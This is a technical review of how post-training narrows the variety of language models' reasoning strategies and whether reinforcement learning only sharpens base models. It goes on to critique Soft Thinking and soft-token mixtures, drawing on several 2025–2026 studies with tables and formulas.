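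If new valid strategies appear at a temperature of 1 without truncation, the usual decoding rule was excluding them, and less restrictive settings can recover them with some loss of accuracy. If the correct traces still share one strategy, the model's own distribution is narrow for that prompt. Strategies that appear only above a temperature of 1 also indicate a narrow distribution, because the model gave them too little probability to show up in ordinary sampling. Researchers should then check whether reordering the prompt changes the result, and compare the model with its base version under identical settings to see whether post-training caused the narrowing.

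## Checking whether post-training causes the narrowing

If the decoding rule does not explain the narrowing, the next step is to find which training stage does. After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. Some developers release a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage. Researchers can give these checkpoints the same problems under the same decoding settings and see after which stage variety falls.

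This comparison can be misleading because later checkpoints are usually more accurate, and giving fewer wrong answers reduces variety even if the correct answers stay just as varied. Each stage also combines a method with a set of training data, so a drop in variety after supervised fine-tuning may come from the particular examples rather than the method.

### Thirteen checkpoints of one model family

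*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with openly released training data. The Think models learned to reason at length by imitating 2.3 million traces from two other models. The Instruct models learned to answer directly by training on examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

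The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarization and story writing. They used four measures: the average distance between output embeddings, the Vendi score, the number of distinct word sequences, and a classifier's judgement of whether outputs contradict each other. The changes in embedding distance, as percentages of the base model's value, were:

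| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect on variety in both Think and Instruct, but it lowered variety in Think and raised it in Instruct. Instruct's fine-tuning used a different dataset and started from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62% of its variety, not from the base model, and restored some of that loss. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using examples from more than two source models, but the two datasets also differed in format and content, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of sources.

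Reinforcement learning had little effect on average, but it reduced the variety of the Instruct model's answers to GSM8K by 37% of the base model's variety. The high figure for RL-Zero is also weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. The RL-Zero models solved 49.8% to 61.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model, so training had changed their performance on this test much less.

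The number of distinct word sequences stayed level or rose while embedding distance fell, which means the post-trained models expressed similar content in varied words. On mathematics, between 57% and 64% of the fall in embedding distance remained when the researchers counted only correct outputs. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the fall there came from removing errors.

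To test whether writing a chain of thought makes answers more alike, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block so that the Think models answered immediately. Accuracy fell on every task with checkable answers, by as much as 32% on the hardest, but the variety of answers barely changed. The narrowing therefore comes from the trained weights, not from the reasoning text.

The researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so these results describe the final answers, not the reasoning paths. Two traces could use different methods and end in nearly identical write-ups. The base model has no separate reasoning block, so its scored outputs include any working it wrote, which may exaggerate the difference between it and the Think models.

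### Why rewarding correct answers concentrates probability

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a program typically gives a sampled trace a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises the probability of traces that scored above average. For a model choosing among a few options, the simplest update changes each option's score z by:

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

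Here p is the option's probability, r its reward, r̄ the average reward and η the learning rate. Suppose a model solves a quadratic by factoring with probability 0.50, by the formula with probability 0.30, and by a faulty method with probability 0.20. The first two methods always earn a reward of 1 and the faulty method always earns 0, so the average reward is 0.80. With a learning rate of 5, the first update raises the score for factoring by 0.5 and the score for the formula by 0.3, and lowers the score for the faulty method by 0.8.

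| | Factoring | Formula | Faulty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After one update | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| After two updates | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

After two updates, the formula is less likely than it was at the start, although it never fails. Factoring gains more probability because the model samples it more often, so training reinforces it more. This effect fades as the errors disappear, because every remaining option then earns the average reward. If the formula led to more arithmetic slips than factoring did, factoring would keep earning more reward on average.

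*AGPO* (2026) explains that reinforcing the correct traces in a sample also lowers the probability of all other traces, including those that use correct methods the model has not yet sampled, because probabilities must add up to 1.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, predict that the type of narrowing depends on the training method. They track the log of the probability ratio between two correct traces. If this grows, the more common trace is taking over.

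| Method | How it trains the model | Rate of change of log(pₐ/p_b) | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Imitates the model's own correct traces | (pₐ − p_b)/ρ | The most common correct trace takes over |
| GRPO | Rewards each trace relative to others for the same problem | 0 | Shares drift at random until few traces remain |
| DPO | Favours the better answer in each pair | Negative when a is more common | Shares of the preferred traces even out |

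In the formula for STaR, ρ is the total probability of all correct traces. If there are two correct traces with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, the rate is (0.50 − 0.30)/0.80 = 0.25, and it increases as the gap between them widens.

For GRPO, the prediction of no change holds only on average. One group of eight samples may happen to contain four successes by factoring and one by the formula, and training on that group shifts the balance between the two methods. The reward does not correct this shift, and a method that stops appearing in the samples can no longer be rewarded.

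The worked example gives a less neutral result because it uses a different update rule. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that equal rewards raise the probabilities of correct traces by equal percentages, whereas the simple rule above gives the more common option a larger percentage increase. In a real network, all traces share the same weights, so neither rule describes training exactly.

DPO, a form of preference tuning, is predicted to even out the probabilities of traces, not strategies. If factoring can be worded in 30 ways and the formula in 10, giving all 40 traces equal probability still gives factoring 75% of the total. The prediction also doesn't account for everything that happens in practice, since preference tuning reduced variety in Olmo's Instruct models by 23% of the base model's level across a wide range of tasks.

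### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

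Lucky guesses do not fully explain this result. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for five of the six problems they could judge. The gap remained when they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, so lower entropy is only part of the cause.

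They also argue that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on traces from the trained model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a low value means the text is predictable to the base model. Perplexity on the trained model's traces was about as low as on the base model's own more predictable traces.

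This average can hide decisive steps that the base model would rarely take. If four tokens in a 1,000-token trace each have a probability of 0.01 under the base model, they add less than 2% to the perplexity, but the base model has only a one in 100 million chance of choosing all four. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model gives most of the trace's tokens high probability, but it doesn't show that the model would be likely to write the trace.

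Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model did extend what a model could solve. A model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces had a higher pass@k than its base model throughout the tested range. This is compatible with the loss of variety in Olmo's Think models, because pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, regardless of how many ways it solves each one.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an emerging compromise, in which reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training works poorly beyond that edge. When every sample for a problem is wrong, training has no successful trace to reinforce, so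 it needs some outside structure, such as a planned sequence of problems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@k falls because training continues on problems the model has already solved. Suppose one of eight samples for a problem is correct. At a success rate of 1/8, pass@256 is:

$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1-10^{-15}$$

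Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate probability on fewer traces. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of mathematics problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During the same training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. Chance may account for some of these changes, since a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem has a 28% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

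A second experiment avoids selecting problems by their earlier failures. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on training problems it had failed in all eight samples, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With no correct traces to reinforce, these updates could only lower the probability of failed ones. A group with only failed traces would give GRPO no training signal, because it scores each trace relative to the group's average.

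They then developed a method that gives most weight to these unsolved problems. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, but the gain was at most 0.4 points on three of them. On AIME 2025, it scored 63.3% compared with the base model's 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. The method therefore did more to prevent a drop in pass@256 than to raise it above the base model's level.

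The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint, but mainly sharpened the model when applied after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. A gain at k = 32 does not settle the dispute, because base models sometimes overtake trained ones only at much larger k.

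Newer models still show the original pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The two pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, using 120 AIME problems and 512 samples per problem from each model. GRPO nearly doubled Qwen3-4B-Base's single-attempt accuracy, but at k = 256 the trained model scored 61.4% and the base model 61.6%.

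They also tested whether the accuracy gain requires the narrowing that comes with it. In a combined system, the base model wrote the text except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models had different top-ranked tokens. At those positions, the system used the trained model's choice. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and raised pass@256 to 67.5%.

The combined system clearly beat the trained model at k = 256, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A system can therefore keep most of the accuracy gain while solving a broader range of problems than the trained model, but this requires running two models at every step. Power sampling from the base model, which only sharpens its distribution, gave no consistent gain on AIME, so the trained model's choices contributed something beyond sharpening.

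### Strategy counts before and after reinforcement learning

How much reinforcement learning appears to narrow a model depends on what researchers count. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem and treated the first 300 characters of each as its opening. The base model produced 15.6 distinct openings on average, and the trained model produced 3.2. But the trained model typically started with "Alright, I have this problem", which doesn't commit it to any method. The number of distinct final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0, and some of that fall reflects higher accuracy.

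Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) counted strategies directly in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*. They also started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and trained it with GRPO and with five methods intended to encourage exploration. For each problem, they sampled responses from each version until they had 32 correct ones or reached 256 in total, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the count.

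One AI model summarised the approach behind each response, and another grouped the summaries by their main mathematical idea, without knowing which version had written the responses. When a different AI model repeated the grouping, the two sets of groups had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.72, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Base | Distinct strategies in 32 correct responses |
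|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.86 |
| GRPO | 1.74 |
| HAPO | 1.85 |
| 80/20 | 1.90 |
| EntropyAdv | 1.91 |
| RLRT | 2.10 |
| EAPO | 2.42 |

The base model averaged fewer than two strategies per problem, and GRPO lowered that average by only 0.12, so for this model and these problems, most of the narrowness was present before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning can also add variety. EAPO, the method Yeo and colleagues propose, raised the average by 30%.

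EAPO gives more credit to uncertain choices in successful traces and larger penalties to confident choices in failed ones. This is meant to make rare successes more common without suppressing alternatives that might still work. EntropyAdv, which rewards high entropy directly, ended training with higher next-token entropy than EAPO but averaged only 1.91 strategies, so EAPO's gains did not come from keeping entropy as high as possible.

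The small change under GRPO may not hold more widely. The comparison covers only 27 of 123 competition problems, because a problem was included only if every version of the model produced 32 correct responses within 256 attempts. This leaves out the hardest problems, where a rare strategy may be the only one that works. The difference of 0.12 per problem amounts to about three strategies across all 27 problems. Each method was trained only once and fairly briefly, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment much of the loss in pass@256 came late in training. Counting distinct strategies can also miss a shift in how often a model uses each one, which the effective number of strategies would show.

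The count also doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning, since all the trained versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Olmo's answers lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning, but without strategy counts for those checkpoints, we can't tell whether their reasoning narrowed by a similar amount.

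## Testing whether a model follows only the top-ranked token of a mixture

If neither the decoding rule nor post-training fully explains the narrowing, the network itself may be unable to follow two continuations at once. Researchers test this by feeding it a soft token, which is a weighted average of token embeddings, and checking whether the next prediction reflects all the tokens in the average or only the one with the largest weight.

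### Soft Thinking

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed using soft tokens throughout a model's reasoning, without any extra training. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Instead of passing on the embedding of one chosen token, Soft Thinking feeds the model an average of the embeddings e, weighted by the next-token probabilities p:

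$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

If "Factor" has probability 0.6 and "Using" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "Factor" plus 0.4 times that of "Using". Before mixing the embeddings, the method applies a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, keeps a limited number of leading tokens and rescales their probabilities. The reasoning ends when the end-of-reasoning marker becomes the top-ranked token, and the model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

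Zhang and colleagues claim that soft tokens let a model "implicitly explore multiple reasoning paths in parallel". Their argument starts from the exact probability of an answer y to a question x, which is a sum over every possible next token t. They replace the sum with a single evaluation at the average token, and repeat this at every step:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)\;\approx\;p(y\mid x,\tilde e)$$

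The two sides are guaranteed to be equal only if the output depends linearly on the input embedding. For a function that squares its input, the average of the outputs for 0 and 2 is 2, but the output for the average input is 1. Language models contain many nonlinear operations, so the approximation could be good or poor. Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores as evidence for it and did not measure its error directly.

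Those scores were slightly higher for Soft Thinking. Across four mathematics and science benchmarks, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 83.8% with ordinary sampling, 84.7% with greedy decoding and 86.3% with Soft Thinking. But the Soft Thinking figure is the best result from up to 16 combinations of two stopping settings, which gives it an advantage over the baselines. On AIME 2024, Soft Thinking's score of 83.3% corresponds to 25 of 30 problems, one more than greedy decoding.

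The stopping settings are for Cold Stop, a rule that ends the reasoning once entropy has stayed low for a set number of steps. Without this rule, the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and it scored 73.3% on AIME 2024.

### Three models on eight benchmarks

Wu and colleagues tested Soft Thinking on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, using Zhang and colleagues' code and the same temperature and top-p. The eight benchmarks comprised four sets of competition mathematics, three programming tests and GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The average scores were:

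| Model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 71.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9% | 83.0% | 79.2% |

Soft Thinking did worse than ordinary sampling in all three models. Wu and colleagues conclude that it behaves like greedy decoding. The DeepSeek model's results fit that conclusion almost exactly, but Skywork's score with soft tokens fell between its greedy and sampled scores.

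QwQ-32B had nearly the same average score with greedy decoding as with sampling, so greedy behaviour alone would not have lowered its score. Yet Soft Thinking scored 2.6 points below greedy decoding, so something else about soft tokens must have lowered the score. This matters because Wu and colleagues used QwQ-32B's reasoning to analyse how models process soft tokens.

One possible cause is the stopping rule, Cold Stop, which Wu and colleagues do not include in their description of Soft Thinking. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they measured 57.7% for QwQ-32B, while Zhang and colleagues had measured 57.0% without Cold Stop and 62.7% with it.

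However, Cold Stop does not reliably improve scores. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) ran QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 with two Cold Stop thresholds. Soft Thinking scored 75.8% and 76.3%, compared with 77.3% for ordinary decoding, though it used up to 12% fewer tokens.

### Comparing the mixture with each of its tokens

To find out how QwQ-32B processes a soft token, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million steps of its reasoning on AIME 2024 and 2025. At steps with a mixture, they ran the model separately on the whole soft token, only its top-ranked token, and only its second-ranked token. They compared the next-token distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.69.

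The divergence between the soft token's prediction and the top-ranked token's was concentrated around 0, while the divergence from the second-ranked token's was often close to the maximum. In one example, a step mixed "so" with "let", and the model continued with "I", which fits "so" but not "let".

This pattern looks like evidence that the network ignores the second token, but a network that used both tokens perfectly would produce nearly the same pattern if the mixture was lopsided. Suppose "Factor" has a probability of 0.94, "Using" has 0.03, and many other tokens share the rest. A top-p of 0.95 keeps the first two, and rescaling gives them weights of about 0.97 and 0.03. A perfect parallel reader would predict the weighted average of what follows each token:

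$$P_{\text{parallel}} = 0.97\,P_1 + 0.03\,P_2$$

If the two tokens lead to entirely different continuations, the expected divergences are:

| Weights in the mixture | How the network reads it | Divergence from the first token | Divergence from the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 and 0.03 | First token only | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.97 and 0.03 | Both in parallel | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | First token only | 0 | 0.69 |
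| 0.6 and 0.4 | Both in parallel | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The divergence test can therefore distinguish the two kinds of network only at steps where the weights are fairly even. Wu and colleagues plotted each divergence against entropy, but they describe only where the points concentrate overall and give no averages for the more even mixtures, so the plot is weak evidence for their hypothesis.

A better test compares the network's prediction with the weighted average itself. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, did this for models that fill in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They compared the predictions with two references, which for two tokens with weights w₁ and w₂ are:

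$$P_{\text{add}} = w_1P_1 + w_2P_2, \qquad P_{\text{mult}} \propto P_1^{\,w_1}P_2^{\,w_2}$$

The additive reference keeps continuations that either token supports, while the multiplicative one gives more weight to continuations that both tokens allow. Suppose two tokens have equal weights. The first gives continuations A, B and C probabilities of 0.899, 0.001 and 0.100, and the second gives them 0.001, 0.899 and 0.100. The additive reference leaves C at 0.10, but the multiplicative one raises it to 0.63.

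In all four models that Kawamura and colleagues tested, the predictions were closer to the multiplicative reference than to the additive one. For LLaDA, the divergence was 0.041 from the multiplicative reference and 0.210 from the additive one. A network can thus depart from parallel reading without simply following the larger component. However, the comparison did not include a reference that used only the top-ranked token, and the results may not carry over to models that generate text from left to right.

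### Most mixtures are nearly pure

Most mixtures are lopsided. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the entropy of the weights in soft tokens and found a mean of 0.18 nats for QwQ-32B and 0.10 nats for Qwen2-1.5B, a small base model. A mixture of two tokens with an entropy of 0.18 nats has weights of about 0.96 and 0.04. For QwQ-32B, the standard deviation was 0.34 nats, nearly twice the mean, so some mixtures were much more even than average.

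We would expect this given the large share of near-certain tokens in Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B traces. At most steps, a soft token gives the network almost no alternatives to explore in parallel.

The more even mixtures may not combine different strategies either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked at the leading predictions at selected steps of five problems and found that they were often competing punctuation marks or prepositions. For example, a mixture of "(" and "{" reflects uncertainty about notation, not about how to solve the problem. Five problems are too few to show how often a mixture combines two strategies, but the finding matches the earlier evidence that many high-entropy tokens only affect wording.

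Near-pure mixtures also make it hard to interpret Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' swap test. At every 50th step of a Soft Thinking run, they ran the network once with the soft token and once with its top-ranked token alone, leaving all earlier soft tokens in place. They compared the internal vectors from the two runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For QwQ-32B, the average across layers, steps and problems was 0.996.

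The swap thus made little difference, but it also changed the input very little. If two embeddings have equal length and are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between a mixture with weights of 0.956 and 0.044 and the first embedding is:

$$\frac{0.956}{\sqrt{0.956^2+0.044^2}} = 0.999$$

For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 0.83. A similarity of 0.996 inside the network therefore does not show that the network removed the second token, since that token barely affected the input. The result does show that Soft Thinking, as people use it, makes little difference to the model's computation at a typical step.

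### Reading the layers with the logit lens

The logit lens is a technique for estimating what a network would predict partway through its computation. A language model processes each input through a series of layers, and each layer updates an internal vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix U to get a score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector h from an earlier layer, ℓ:

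$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(U h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

For example, if the lens gives "quadratic" a high probability at layer 20 of 64, the vector at that layer already points towards "quadratic" as the next token. The method can miss information because ordinary training does not require earlier layers to store predictions in the format that the last layer uses.

Wu and colleagues applied the lens to mixtures that avoid the near-purity problem. They selected steps at which the top two tokens led to very different predictions, then set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. At each layer, they took the top five tokens for each component on its own and counted how many appeared among the top ten for the mixture. The top ten can hold both sets of five, so a network that processed both components in parallel could keep most of each set.

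Over the first two or three layers, the overlap rose for both components. After that, the first token's overlap climbed to 1.0, while the second token's declined but stayed above zero because the two components shared some predictions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network begins with both paths and gradually prunes the second.

This is the best evidence in the paper, since 0.6 and 0.4 are close enough that a model processing both tokens in parallel should have retained both sets of predictions. It has two weaknesses. First, the count treats all five predictions alike, so the second token's overlap could fall because its four least likely continuations dropped out, even if its most likely one remained. Second, the token with the larger weight was also the one the model had ranked first, so the model may have favoured it because it fitted the preceding text better, not because it had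 more weight in the mixture. Giving the second-ranked token the weight of 0.6 would separate these explanations.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the lens to compare the entropy of QwQ-32B's predictions at five layers during Soft Thinking and greedy decoding. The results were almost identical, with high entropy in the early and middle layers and almost none at the last. They argue that a model holding several paths in parallel should have had higher entropy throughout.

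However, the expected difference is small when the mixtures are nearly pure. The entropy of an average of several distributions can exceed the average of their entropies by at most the entropy of the weights, which here averages 0.18 nats. The maximum entropy for a vocabulary of QwQ-32B's size is 11.9 nats, so even perfect parallel reading would barely change the profile.

The lens gave a similar result in the swap test. The KL divergence between predictions from the soft token and from its top-ranked token was about 0.0001 in the middle layers and at most about 0.1 at any layer. These runs also stopped after 2,048 tokens, while QwQ-32B's full solutions to the same mathematics problems averaged about 4,300, so the measurements mostly cover the earlier part of the reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested evenly weighted mixtures and an untrained network, which address the near-purity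 problem more directly.

### Overlap with greedy traces

Wu and colleagues also checked whether Soft Thinking produces the same text as greedy decoding. A soft trace contains no words, so they recorded the top-ranked token at each step. They compared the result with the greedy trace using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. For example, "So I need to solve this" and "So I have to solve this" share five of six words in order, which gives a score of 0.83.

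The soft traces overlapped with the greedy ones much more than ordinary sampled traces did. Wu and colleagues call this the "Greedy Pitfall", in which the model follows its most confident continuation and so makes that path even more dominant at the next step.

A high overlap would also be likely if the network processed mixtures in parallel. The comparison keeps only the top-ranked token at each step, so a second path could persist in the soft tokens without appearing in the text. The overlap does explain why Soft Thinking adds little variety across samples. Unlike ordinary sampling, Soft Thinking involves no random choices, so repeated runs on one question should produce nearly the same trace.

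The overlap fell as the traces grew longer. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the lower-ranked tokens in a mixture sometimes change the reasoning. If they are right, the top-ranked token usually dominates but does not determine everything that follows.

### Randomised soft tokens

To restore variety, Wu and colleagues randomised the weights of each soft token. Their most successful method adds a random number g, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the log of each token's probability p:

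$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i+\log p_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k+\log p_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The new weights, y, replace the probabilities in the mixture. The setting τ controls how even they are, and a value near 0 puts almost all the weight on one token. Suppose "Factor" has probability 0.6 and "Using" has 0.4, their random numbers are 0.2 and 1.1, and τ is 0.5. The less likely token, "Using", then gets a weight of 0.73, and "Factor" gets 0.27.

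With Gumbel noise, each token receives the largest weight with exactly its original probability. "Using" therefore has the largest weight in 40% of draws, the same rate at which ordinary sampling would pick it. If a network follows only the token with the largest weight, randomised soft tokens should work about as well as ordinary sampling.

That is close to what happened. With τ set to 0.5, average scores rose to 79.6% for the DeepSeek model, 83.6% for QwQ-32B and 84.6% for Skywork. The DeepSeek model gained 8 points over plain Soft Thinking, but 7 of those only brought it back to the level of ordinary sampling. This recovery supports the view that a lack of randomness was lowering Soft Thinking's scores, but is not evidence of parallel reasoning.

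All three models also scored between 1.05 and 1.63 points higher on average than with ordinary sampling, and using only the largest component would not explain that improvement. The gains are small, though, and Wu and colleagues chose τ after trying seven values, without mentioning a separate set of problems for tuning. QwQ-32B and Skywork each gained about 5 points on GPQA-Diamond, or ten questions out of 198, which accounts for about half of QwQ-32B's average gain and two fifths of Skywork's.

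A second method drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of proportions. It beat plain Soft Thinking on all three models but exceeded ordinary sampling only on Skywork, by 0.1 points. Wu and colleagues found that its settings produced either nearly pure tokens or mixtures close to the original, so the method could not make the weights both random and well mixed.

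Wu and colleagues also found that Gumbel noise raised pass@k above ordinary sampling on MATH-500. This held for four Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at every k they tested up to 32. They interpreted the result as stronger exploration, but they did not count how many strategies the models used. The method with Gumbel noise already scored higher at k = 1, so higher accuracy could explain at least part of the difference. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) later used Gumbel noise in reinforcement learning with soft tokens.

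### Inputs that the model never received in training

All of these experiments give a model a kind of input it did not receive in training. Pretraining and the usual post-training supply the embedding of one token at a time, while a soft token is a point between embeddings. A model might therefore fail to use a mixture because it cannot carry two paths, or because it never learned to interpret such an input.

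Wu and colleagues argue that averaging reduces this problem, because a weighted average stays within the region that the vocabulary's embeddings enclose. But a point in that region can still be unfamiliar to the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that soft tokens take the model outside its training distribution, and introduced Cold Stop partly to limit the resulting repetition. *CoTS* (2026) warns that repeatedly feeding soft vectors to a model without retraining it can make its output unstable or repetitive.

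More extreme inputs lowered scores much further. When Zhang and colleagues weighted the top five tokens equally at every step, QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell to 6.7%. This test doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because equal weights also add four tokens that don't belong at steps where one token is nearly certain.

Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) studied the effect of including mixtures in training in *Soft Teacher Forcing*. They first fine-tuned Google's Gemma2-2B on worked solutions in ordinary tokens. This model scored 44.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 41.6% with Soft Thinking. Greedy decoding also had the higher average on three other mathematics benchmarks.

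They then fine-tuned the model on inputs that combined the correct token with the model's own predicted mixture. Its GSM8K score with greedy decoding rose to 49.3%, but even after this training, ordinary tokens still worked better than soft ones in most cases. However, the training target was always the next token of a single correct solution, so nothing in the training encouraged the model to carry the alternatives forward.

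Even if mixtures are unfamiliar inputs, the experiments still count against the original claim for Soft Thinking, that existing models can explore several paths when they receive mixtures. But the unfamiliarity limits what the experiments can show about ordinary reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as an internal state that encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations. When a model reads an equation and gives "Factor" a probability of 0.6 and "Using" 0.3, its final internal state meets that definition, even if the model would ignore one of the two words in a mixture.

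It is still unclear whether the network represents the unchosen method after the trace begins with the other. Researchers could test this without soft tokens by letting the model write "Factor" and then looking for signs of the quadratic formula in its internal vectors over the next few sentences. They would also need to remove any such signs and check whether the model became less likely to switch methods later, because information can be present in a network without affecting what it writes.

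## Why mixtures of tokens collapse inside pretrained models

Most soft tokens in real reasoning put nearly all their weight on one token, so they provide little evidence about whether a network can carry two at once. In a better test, *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) mixed pairs of words in chosen proportions, put each mixture into a short question, and compared trained networks with copies with random parameters.

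### Putting a mixture into a question

One prompt is "Name the color of [_]. One word only.", where the blank holds a weighted average of the embeddings of "coal" and "sky". If "coal" has weight w, a model that kept both words in proportion to their weights would answer "black" with probability w and "blue" with probability 1 − w. The benchmark has 1,000 such items, covering colour, temperature, size, speed, hardness, weight and brightness. For each word on its own, the model had to give the expected answer a probability of at least 0.5.

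Because w runs from 0 to 1, either word can have the larger weight. This avoids a weakness of Wu and colleagues' layer-by-layer test, in which the token with the larger weight was also the one the model had ranked first.

When a mixture was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", the answer should have been red 50% of the time. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the prediction was 99.5% red.

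To measure the same effect inside the network, Backour compared the internal vector h(w) for a mixture with the vectors for the two pure words, h(0) and h(1). The recovered weight is the mixture's position along the line between them:

$$\alpha(w)=\frac{\langle h(w)-h(0),\;h(1)-h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the pure words are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and a mixture with w = 0.6 ends up at (9, 3). The recovered weight is 0.9, so the network has turned a 60/40 mixture into something close to 90/10. The second coordinate, 3, doesn't affect the recovered weight, so the measure misses any movement off the line between the two words.

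The preservation score, which the paper calls CALIB, summarises the average error over all weights:

$$\text{CALIB}=1-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\alpha(w)-w|\,\big]$$

The constant Z scales the score so that perfect preservation gets 1 and a sudden switch from one word to the other at w = 0.5 gets 0. With evenly spaced weights, a sudden switch has an average error of 0.25, so a score of 0.332 means an average error of about 0.17, and a score of 0.732 means about 0.07.

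### Trained networks and untrained copies

Backour tested eight models and built five randomly initialised copies of each. The copies have the same layers and the same nonlinear operations, but have learned nothing. The scores at the final layer were:

| Model | Trained | Untrained copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.274 |
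| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 | 0.481 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 | 0.290 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.227 | 0.581 | 0.354 |
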